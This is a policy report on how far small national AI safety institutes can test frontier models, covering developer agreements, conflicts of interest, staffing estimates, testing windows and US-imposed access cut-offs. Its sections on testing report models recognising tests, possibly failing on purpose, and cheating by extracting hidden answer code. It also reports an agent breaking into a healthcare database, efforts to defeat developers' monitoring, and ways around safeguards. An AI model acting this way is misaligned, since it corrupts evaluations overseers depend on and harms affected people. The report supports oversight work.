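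Legal powers haven't worked especially well for the AI Office either. As Constantin reported, it has struggled to get documents and access, including for Anthropic's Mythos, even though Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The UK institute, which had no power to demand anything, tested Mythos and published findings within a week of the model's announcement. This may be the best evidence for working through agreements, but it is a single case, and Anthropic might have been less forthcoming with an institute that had less to teach it.

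### Who chooses the model and the questions

The obvious weakness of these agreements is that the developer decides which model an institute sees, when, with what access and for which questions. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model even to the UK institute.

These choices can shape a result without anyone lying. A developer can offer last year's model, send the new one two days before release, or leave the safeguards on during testing. It can also steer the joint work towards a subject unlikely to cause it trouble. Both of South Korea's June agreements cover Korean language and culture, which the Korean institute knows better than the developer does, but a bad result there is unlikely to delay a launch in California.

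The developer may also want the same government as a customer. Anthropic signed each of its four agreements in the table at about the time it opened or announced an office in the country concerned. Anthropic (2026) presented the South Korean agreement in the same post as its Seoul office and new partnerships with Korean businesses. One innocent explanation is that senior executives visit for an office opening and can sign agreements while they are there. DigitalToday reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer discussed safety and cybersecurity with the South Korean ministry in the same few days that OpenAI signed agreements with the state water company and a public technology lender.

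Singapore has the most complicated relationship with a developer. More than 1,500 officers of its government technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool, and its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in the company in February 2026, according to Koh. A damaging report on Anthropic from the Singaporean institute could therefore reduce the value of the state's investment. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, which signed Anthropic's safety agreement, also has a memorandum with OpenAI that brings more than S$300 million to the country. That is six times the five-year grant to the centre that houses the institute.

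The Canadian government is both a customer and a funder of Cohere. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* that the company's first public federal contract, in February 2026, was for a model to run an AI assistant for all public servants. That contract is small, but Cohere will also receive a subsidy of up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million computing project, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*. The same ministry houses the Canadian institute, whose five-year budget is about a fifth of that subsidy.

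In Australia, the ministers' briefing lists three aims for the government's meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The first is to encourage Anthropic to invest in the country. Safety doesn't appear by name, although the last aim is to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. In emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released, an official told Anthropic in February that the government had accepted its changes to the draft "with only two minor exceptions". The emails don't show what Anthropic changed, and the changes may have been trivial.

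In March an Australian official asked Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the government's new expectations for data centres, and the signed version commits Anthropic to align its Australian operations with them. So a mid-sized country can get a specific commitment from a frontier developer when it has something the developer wants, such as land and power for data centres. Australia apparently didn't use that bargaining power to get access to models.

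None of this proves that an institute has softened a finding to please a developer, but institutes have published few findings they could have softened. The more likely harm is that an institute never requests a test that might embarrass a developer, because its ministry is negotiating an investment with that company.

### What institutes and developers reply

The Australian memorandum directly addresses the worry about customers: it gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions, and it leaves the government free to deal with other companies in the same way. Every such agreement should have a clause like this, though the clause can't stop an official from privately being lenient with an important investor.

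A second answer is to sign with several developers. A critic of the Australian agreement told the news agency AAP that ensuring Anthropic's models were safe wouldn't be enough if Google's and OpenAI's weren't. That concern gained support in September 2026, when the prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian healthcare database in June. South Korea has cooperation agreements with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it depends less on any one company's goodwill. If one of them refuses a test that the others allow, the ministry can at least ask why. But a team of six technical evaluators can't do much with four partners at once.

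Singapore's IMDA defends partnerships by arguing that AI is moving too fast for anyone to manage alone. It also argues that early access lets trusted partners strengthen their defences, as Lee reported. That is a good argument for almost any kind of access, because a bank or a power company can use a powerful model to find holes in its own software even if the developer chose the model and the date. But an institute needs more control to find out whether the developer's claims are true.

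Developers' main argument for controlling publication is that evaluators' findings could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish for this reason, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model fails could help a competitor or teach criminals how to get past its safeguards. It is unclear whether any of the smaller institutes has accepted such terms, but Kim Myung-joo's promise to publish South Korea's results unless the developer refuses comes close to accepting them voluntarily.

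A developer veto over publication makes an institute's public record misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose an institute tests ten models and finds serious faults in three, and the developers of those three refuse publication. The public sees seven favourable reports and concludes that every model the institute examined was fine. This can happen even if each developer had a decent reason to refuse.

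### Terms that would help

A better agreement would specify which models the small institute tests and when, instead of leaving those choices to the developer. It could cover every model the developer gives any other government for testing, and every model for which the developer publishes a claim about dangerous abilities. The institute could get access on the same day as larger institutes, or at least ten working days before release. The developer would also have to tell the institute about any changes to the model after the test, because the result might no longer apply.

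The institute would need access to a version of the model with its safeguards removed, the model's reasoning, and the logs behind the claims it wants to check. It should choose its own questions, and the developer should promise to delete them afterwards and not to train on them. The institute would have to trust that the developer had deleted them, unless the agreement allowed an outside audit.

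Before the institute published a report, the developer could have ten days to mark trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The institute would remove these but keep its conclusion, and someone acceptable to both sides would settle disputes. The institute could also list every model it had tested, what access it had, and whether the developer had asked it to withhold any results. In the example above, readers would then see ten tests and seven reports, and could ask about the other three. A list is of little help without these details, as with the Korean institute's list of 42 models without results.

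An agreement should set a deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic told reporters in Singapore that it would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. That may be sincere, but it lets the company decide what is responsible. A term such as "within 72 hours of confirming the incident" would leave less room for interpretation. In return, the small institute would have to store the information securely, vet its staff and promise to report its own leaks just as quickly.

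The safety institute should be a party to the agreement, as it is in Japan and in South Korea's agreement with OpenAI, so that it can ask for a test without going through officials who have other goals. If a ministry that also promotes investment signs the agreement, its officials can give up a safety term in exchange for a data centre.

A developer has little obvious reason to agree to all of this for a country with six evaluators. Several institutes could ask for the same terms together, which would also spare the developer ten separate negotiations. But a developer that dislikes the terms can hire a private group instead and still advertise independent testing. When Google DeepMind (2025) described its partnership with the UK institute, it also named private groups that test its models, such as Apollo Research.

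A government may have the most influence over a developer as its customer, although that relationship also causes the conflict of interest. A purchase contract is binding, unlike the Australian and Canadian memoranda. Canada could use the contract for its public servants' assistant to secure the Canadian institute's right to test each new version of Cohere's model and publish the findings. Singapore could ask the same of Anthropic for the coding tool that its engineers use every day. But such a condition would cover only the models that a government buys, and Anthropic at first kept Mythos off the market because of what it could do.

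## How much of a disclosure thirty people can check

Even if a developer accepted all of those terms and gave a small institute the model, the logs and ten working days, the institute would still need enough people to do the testing. Thirty people is far fewer than the UK institute's 200 or so, but it is close to the size of METR, a leading independent tester, which lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff.

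### How many models a year

A rough estimate divides the time an institute has for testing by the time one model takes:

models per year = (staff × technical share × working days × share of time spent testing) ÷ (subjects × person-days per subject)

If an institute has 30 staff, half of them technical, and the technical staff work 220 days a year and spend 40% of that time on testing, it has 30 × 0.5 × 220 × 0.4 = 1,320 person-days a year for testing. The rest of their time goes to building tests, research, guidance and meetings. If the institute tests each model on four subjects (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and safeguards) and each subject takes 60 person-days, one model takes 240 person-days. The institute can then test 5.5 models a year.

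Some of these values have evidence behind them. The assumed technical share of one half is close to the UK institute's, which Japan's Cabinet Office put at 45%. The 60 person-days, or three people working for 20 days, fit a 2024 guide to testing what models can do by themselves, in which METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do a thorough job within a month. The 40% is a guess, because there seems to be no published figure for the share of time that institutes spend on testing.

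| Assumption changed | Person-days for testing | Person-days per model | Models a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,320 | 240 | 5.5 |
| 45% technical staff, as at the UK institute | 1,188 | 240 | 5 |
| Six technical evaluators, as in South Korea | 528 | 240 | 2.2 |
| 60 staff, Japan's goal for March 2027 | 2,640 | 240 | 11 |
| One subject instead of four | 1,320 | 60 | 22 |

The institutes' records vary much more than this, mostly because a "test" can involve almost any amount of work. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year. It had about 130 staff in the middle of that period, so on the same assumptions it spent around 340 person-days on each system. At that rate, a team of thirty could study about four a year. South Korea's six evaluators tested 42 models in 16 months, so they spent at most 42 person-days on each model across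 all subjects.

CAISI, the US centre, says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Its staff numbered somewhere between a dozen and 60. This is limited evidence that a small team can do such work alone, because CAISI can call on a task force of national security experts from across the federal government and hasn't said how thorough the evaluations were.

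Developers release models faster than a team of thirty could test them thoroughly. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic refused to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). Testing all five models thoroughly would take the team 11 months, or five and a half if the institute doubled its staff to 60.

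Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) covers GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from August. Adding it and Anthropic's Opus 5, from July, brings the count to seven models in three months, or 28 a year. That count excludes models from Google, Meta and all other developers. An institute would need about 150 staff to test 28 models a year in all four subjects.

A small institute wouldn't need to test every model equally. Sol and Luna belong to the same family as Astra, so a lighter check might be enough for them. METR has partly moved away from testing one model at a time. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model reports for 2025 and only two for 2026 up to late September. Meanwhile, METR carried out a joint assessment of the risks inside four companies. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues that assessing a company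 repeatedly is much more promising for finding misaligned models than testing at each release. A small institute could save a lot of work by doing the same, but METR had access to the companies' internal models and private information about how they used them, and no smaller institute is known to have that access.

### Days to test a model

An annual average also leaves out the deadline. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing windows that developers and testers have published. An AI model did much of the research, which the blogger spot-checked. Many windows aren't public, so those listed may not be typical. The last row comes from MindStudio.

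| Model | Tester | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US centre | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US centre | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days |
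| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Roughly three days |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. If all 15 technical staff at the small institute worked on nothing else, they could do 240 person-days of work in 16 working days, which is within the EU's period. In three working days they could do 45 person-days, less than a fifth of the work. An institute with 90 specialists could in theory finish in three days, but the work would have to divide perfectly among them, and it never does.

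Some of the work can't go faster with more people. Bowley (2026) reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a single long run in one of the UK institute's cyber tests took about ten hours. An institute can start many runs at once, but if the morning's results show that the test was set up wrongly, it has to start again, and with three days it gets perhaps two more tries.

Apollo Research chose not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the experiments to take significant time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. They argue that more time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat runs, but note that long windows take up developers' staff time and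 can delay a release. Short windows therefore limit large institutes too, and a small institute could gain more from two extra weeks than from ten extra people.

### What a test costs to run

Computing is still fairly cheap for most tests. The UK institute let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 a run and a maximum below $60. At that average, fifty tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $5,000. The staff time costs several times more. At the C$200,000 a year assumed earlier for a Canadian post, 60 person-days come to about C$55,000.

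Testing a model with fewer tokens can understate its abilities. About 8% of the UK institute's tasks were solved only when it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. The joint exercise in 2025 had found little benefit beyond 1 million, so a small institute that copied that exercise's settings today could badly underestimate a new model.

The cost also rises steeply with the length of the task. According to The Decoder, the UK institute found that a task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. Bowley cites about $80 for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, and says that Mythos costs five times as much per token. Ten week-long tasks with five attempts each, at 2 billion tokens an attempt, would therefore cost about $80,000 with Opus 4.6 and $400,000 with Mythos. The Mythos runs would use a large share of the few million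 Canadian dollars a year that Canada's institute has outside its research grants.

METR avoids much of this cost because developers give it free tokens. A small institute could ask for free tokens too, but it would need the developer's goodwill for each large test as well as for access to the model.

### Specialists, secrets and sealed rooms

Fifteen technical staff aren't interchangeable. A software engineer can run a biology test, but can't tell whether the model's answer would work in a laboratory. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the US centre's biology test of GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether it was accurate. A model that gave long, confident and useless instructions could therefore look as dangerous as one that gave good ones. To tell the two apart, an institute needs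 a biologist who knows the dangerous details and probably has a security clearance. It needs a second because the first may be on leave during the only week the developer offers.

Good cyber tests need experts too, even before there is a model to test. When the AI Security Institute estimates how long a task models can complete, its longer estimates are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it has few timings of human experts on those six. If the best-funded institute has so few long tasks, a small one will probably have to borrow them or do without. The earlier comparison of budgets showed that public-service pay makes such experts hard to hire. Other employers can offer more. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than Canada has promised its institute for five years.

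Protecting secret information also takes staff. In February, METR (2026) described its precautions for unreleased models. It gives each model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its outputs. Staff sort information into six levels of confidentiality, undergo background checks and practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns staff about the meeting names shown on displays outside rooms. Outside experts test the security at least once a year. These restrictions are sensible, but they are harder on a small team than a large one, because the only person who knows how to fix a broken test may work outside the project and not be allowed to look at it.

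METR still had two near-misses in 2026. In March, someone stole a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. Nobody noticed at first, partly because METR's own tests use so many tokens. In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed its systems. At about the same time, a bug made some sensitive model output accessible from outside, although METR (2026) believes nobody took any. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer.

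An institute that used two of its 15 technical posts for the same purpose would have 13 left for testing, and the estimate would fall from 5.5 models a year to 4.8. A host body with its own security staff, such as France's cybersecurity agency, can do some of this work for an institute.

Tests of hacking skills also have to be isolated from the outside world. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how one of its tests in July 2026 affected a real software project. Isolating a test requires strict network limits, monitoring during the test, and a check beforehand that the task can be solved as intended. AISI also had its engineering, security and cyber teams spend two weeks using AI models to look for faults in a copy of its research platform, and they found several real ones. An institute with thirty staff may not have three such teams, but it could rent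 a sealed testing environment or borrow one from its host.

### When a model recognises the test

Suppose an institute gives a model 200 chances to disable a company's monitoring software, and it never does. This is good evidence if the model treated the scenario as real, but otherwise it may only show that the model behaves well when it detects a test. A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. A harmful action during a test is easier to interpret, because it at least shows that the model is capable of it.

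Even the developers and the best-placed testers struggle to interpret test results. In October 2026 Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in one kind of cyber test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought better training may have helped, while the UK institute couldn't rule out that the models had recognised the test. OpenAI lists its models' awareness of tests among the limits on what its alignment results can show.

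Reading the model's reasoning helps less than it might seem. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the model might be less aware of being tested, or that its awareness might be harder to see.

Models that cheat cause a related problem. METR measures a model by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

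| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The problem wasn't entirely new. Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 had run from 5 to 66 hours. A small institute that ran the same tasks and read only the final score could have reported any of the three numbers without knowing which one it had. Someone has to read the records of suspicious runs, which can be very long, and decide what counts as cheating.

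More staff would help with that reading and with making scenarios more realistic, but they would not make up for a lack of access. METR thinks future models might learn to evade the developer's monitoring instead of behaving better, and that no ordinary test before release can rule this out. To check, an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems. With that access, one or two people can do useful work. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. At OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same in three weeks. These exercises took 15 and 30 person-days, which even South Korea's six evaluators could spare.

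### How much labour software saves

The US centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how far automated tests can get. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July, about 15 working days later. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then ran nine tests of ability in hacking, software, science and mathematics, and also tested the model's safeguards and whether attackers could hijack it.

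Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The centre disagreed, because the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on one of the centre's software tests. A smaller institute would want to check a developer's disclosure much like this.

A small institute could reproduce much of the centre's testing. Eight of the nine ability tests are public, and the centre ran at least some of them in Inspect, the UK institute's free software. METR has released Hawk, its system for running very large numbers of tests in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. Shared software like this can automate most of the work of reproducing a score. But the centre based its objection to Z.ai's claim on the ninth test, which it had written itself and kept private, and someone still has to write tests of that kind.

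Software can also help create realistic scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute used Petri, a shared tool in which one AI model tests another, to build scenarios that the tested models couldn't reliably tell from real use. A small institute could do something similar in its own language, with far fewer people than it would need to write every conversation by hand. It would have to keep updating its scenarios, because newer models might recognise them.

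If automation halved the work to 30 person-days per subject, the team of thirty could test 11 models a year, as many as a team of sixty without it. At 15 person-days, they could test 22. Halving the work seems realistic for tests that already exist. Cutting it to 15 person-days is probably too hopeful for a thorough test, since people still have to check the grading (especially outside English, as the joint exercises showed), look for cheating and decide what the result means. Automation also doesn't reduce the need for the biologist's judgement or the security engineer's work.

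### One subject or four

Thirty people could do all five steps for one subject if enough of them specialise in it. The table applies to a closed model only if its developer consents to the test.

| Step | One subject | All four subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive | Yes, with secure storage and cleared staff | Yes, if each subject has a cleared specialist |
| Understand | Yes | Mostly, but one absence can leave a gap |
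| Reproduce | Yes for released models; before release, if the window is a week or more | About five models a year; too slow for most windows before release |
| Challenge | Yes, by finding faults; confirming that a model is safe is much harder | Mainly with automated tests, which can miss what a specialist would find |
| Act | Yes | Yes, but often on the developer's evidence or a partner's |

The "week or more" assumes that all 15 technical staff can work on the subject. If they can, 60 person-days of work take four working days. If only four specialists can, the same work takes three weeks. Size therefore limits an institute that wants to check everything, but for one subject, the skills of its staff and the length of the window matter more.

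The best compromise may be to divide the team unevenly. Ten of the 15 technical staff could specialise in one subject, such as safeguards in the national language, while the other five ran quick automated checks on the other three subjects. On the same assumptions, the ten would have 880 person-days a year, enough for 14 thorough tests. If the quick checks took 15 person-days per model, the five could check 29 models a year. The institute would then have strong evidence of its own in one subject for about half of the 28 models a year counted above, and a rough check of the other subjects for all of them.

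## Whether access holds when a larger government objects

A team that hopes to check 28 models a year needs access to all of them, and most run on American companies' computers. In 2026 the US government twice intervened between those companies and foreign testers, first with a legal order and then, reportedly, with a private request.

### The June order

Anthropic had given the original Mythos only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In early June it released two successors, Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, for the general public.

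Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, that ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time. They call the order the first use of US export controls on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

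The government's reasons are less certain. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used the technique to find a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find them too, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was equally capable.

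A safety institute ought to be able to check a claim like that by giving both models the same software and comparing the results. That week, a foreign institute could test GPT-5.5 but not Fable 5. It would have made little progress on Fable 5 beforehand, because the model had been public for only about three days. A thorough test of one subject might take 60 person-days, and three testers could have done at most nine in that time.

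The US eased its order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put their number at more than 100. The US lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained less widely available. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank, reports that Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to international partners.

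The order made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy among the countries affected, and the order's wording also covered South Koreans, Singaporeans and Australians. Many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026).

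The UK institute was better off than most. It had tested both models before launch, as a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so it still had its results even if it couldn't rerun the tests. An institute that tests models only after their release, as South Korea's did, would have had almost nothing.

### September and October

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the UK institute access. Relying on a Financial Times report, Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has acknowledged the lack of access.

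On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. Politico thought that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but the company may also have had its own reasons for keeping models from the institute.

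An unnamed US official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy did not stop the UK institute from testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June, perhaps after the Americans had finished. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic refused twice within a month, but Stan's account names only Mythos 5.1.

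The exclusion mattered more than it would have for a model on general sale. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a foreign institute without early access could not get access later or download the weights.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. Neither the president's representatives nor the two developers had commented when Reuters covered the report (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed in a speech that the institute would keep its early access. *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* (Japan Today) adds that the institute had received Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had not yet released. This is good evidence that early access continued, though Google wasn't one of the two companies in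 the dispute.

### What governments asked for

The UK sought an exemption from the June order, but White House officials gave it "zero chance", according to Koopman (2026) in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. G7 leaders, meeting in France that week, discussed access for "trusted partners", according to unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), relaying another report, said the administration had ruled out such access.

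The European Union negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in early June but lost it within days. On 10 September, after Mythos 5.1 had come out, The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported that the European Commission had confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5.

| Who asked | For what | Outcome | Basis |
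| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Exemption from the June order | Refused; the US lifted the whole order two weeks later | Press reports quoting White House officials |
| G7 countries | A "trusted partners" scheme | Nothing conclusive at the summit | Unnamed sources and analysts |
| EU, for ENISA | Mythos 5 | Agreed, lost within days, in place by September | Confirmed by the Commission |
| UK | Continued early access to new models | Retained in October | Confirmed by a UK minister, not by the White House |

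Separate requests by countries with smaller institutes are harder to trace because governments tend to keep such talks private. In January, a member of parliament asked which developers had given the UK institute early access, and the government refused to provide a "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Japan, Canada and France were at least represented at the G7.

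South Korea discussed Mythos with Anthropic in May and signed an agreement with the company in June, but at about that time Anthropic couldn't let any Korean use its two best models. Singapore's October agreement didn't bring priority access either.

### What the British case implies for smaller institutes

Even the UK institute, with its staff and experience, didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, so a smaller institute can't expect to secure access just by hiring. Japan could reach its goal of 100 staff, or the prime minister's figure of 200, and still lose access to a model in the same way.

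The UK institute's skilled staff may still have helped it regain access. It was testing Mythos 5 again in July, about two months before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access. The comparison is rough, though, because the EU's arrangement was brand new and ENISA is a cybersecurity agency rather than a tester of models.

An institute that relies on the UK for pre-release findings would have had none on Mythos 5.1 either, because the UK had none to share. Australia's institute, for example, might be affected. In May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with the UK's AI Security Institute, which announced the agreement. That agreement remains useful for methods and for models that the UK can test.

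A second route to a model also adds little protection if the same decision usually closes both. Suppose a small institute has a partner in London and its own agreement with an American developer, and each route fails for one new model in five. If the failures are unrelated, the institute loses both routes for one model in 25. But if the usual cause is a decision in Washington that closes both, it loses them together for nearly one in five. A customer account has the same weakness, as the June order showed. An agreement with a developer outside the US would add more protection, at least for that developer's models.

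### The case that allied access is durable

These months can also be read more hopefully. The June order lasted 18 days. The September request seems to have ended about six weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, and ENISA eventually got its model. The official who spoke to Politico described a delay in which the US would secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The US also stands to gain from British testing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that the UK was the best in the world at this work. An administration worried about ways around Fable 5's safeguards has good reason to let skilled people look for more.

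This argument is fairly convincing for governments that want a model for their own defence. A cybersecurity agency that gets Mythos 5 three months late can still use it to find holes in hospital software. The argument is much less convincing for testing before release. The published testing windows run from three days to three weeks, so by the end of a six-week delay the developer has already launched the model.

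The October assurance also came from London. Narayan said that Britain had been working closely with the US government to keep its access, which suggests that this access depended on US consent. The US framework for new models remained unpublished, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear on 13 October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The same administration could renew its request for the next model without changing any public rule.

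Britain may also have recovered its access because it had so much to offer. A country with six evaluators can't count on the same treatment. On the evidence so far, the most valued ally can regain access after losing it, but no ally can rely on uninterrupted access.

### Contracts and laws

A contract can protect an institute if a developer changes its mind, but it can't do much against the developer's own government. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but complied at once, and it would have had to comply whatever it had promised a foreign institute. For Mythos 5.1, the value of a contract depends on why the UK was left out, which isn't public. If Anthropic made that choice itself, a binding promise of access might have prevented it. If Anthropic was following a White House request that had no legal force, a contract would at least have given it a reason to refuse.

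Microsoft has gone further than most companies. In 2025 it promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Singapore could ask for a similar clause, since it already has an agreement with Microsoft. But a lawsuit can easily outlast a ten-day testing window, so even a win might come after the launch.

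Contracts could do more once a withdrawn model returns. When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic had added new filters to block attempts to get past its safeguards, so earlier tests had been run on a slightly different product. An agreement could promise the institute a few days with the altered model before it goes back on sale, and could let it keep its original test logs for comparison.

The European Union has the strongest legal right of access. Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act set out the AI Office's powers and let it appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American framework, which gives the US government first sight of models above a classified threshold. The French institute might benefit if the AI Office appointed its specialists. But the EU has already had trouble getting access, and an American company facing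 both a European demand for access and an American ban on granting it would have to break one of the two laws, and would probably obey the American one.

In the House of Lords, a peer argued that the UK institute should have the power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. According to the peer, the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, and Anthropic released them anyway. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle risks in their own sectors. Such a power would help an institute act on its findings, but it would not have helped in June, when Britain wanted the models back. A developer might also respond to such a law in a small country by not selling there.

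American law could make cut-offs easier to predict. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, and that Congress then write them into statute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls for disclosure and review by the courts. Allied institutes would at least know what might end their access, but they might still lose it, because Congress could adopt clear criteria that give foreigners the lowest priority.

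### Bargaining together

American developers need advanced chips, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all have crucial roles in making them. It argues that export controls on frontier AI can't work without such countries, and suggests a coalition with common rules on access, as well as a transatlantic working group to settle disputes. The British minister made a related argument to the Lords, that sovereignty comes from supplying technologies others can't do without.

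Japan and South Korea would therefore have some weight in such a negotiation. Canada, Singapore and Australia would have less, although Australia has land and power for data centres. The main difficulty may be these governments' own priorities. A trade minister is unlikely to threaten chip supplies so that a team of 30 can test a model, and might well accept access for banks and cyber agencies and drop the request for the safety institute. A "trusted partners" scheme limited to the G7 would also exclude three of the six countries with smaller institutes.

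A narrower request might succeed. In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump asked developers to submit models 30 days before general release. Allied governments could ask that the American review take the first ten days and that their own institutes share the other 20. Those 20 days include about 14 working days, enough for five people to do 60 person-days of testing. The US would still go first, so Washington would give up little. But the order is voluntary, and developers would need to keep 30 days free before every launch.

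### Models that stay available

Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of open-weight models once they publish the weights, though he thinks governments can still apply controls at other points. An institute that runs its copy on a rented American cloud service could therefore still be cut off, while one with its own processors would be much safer.

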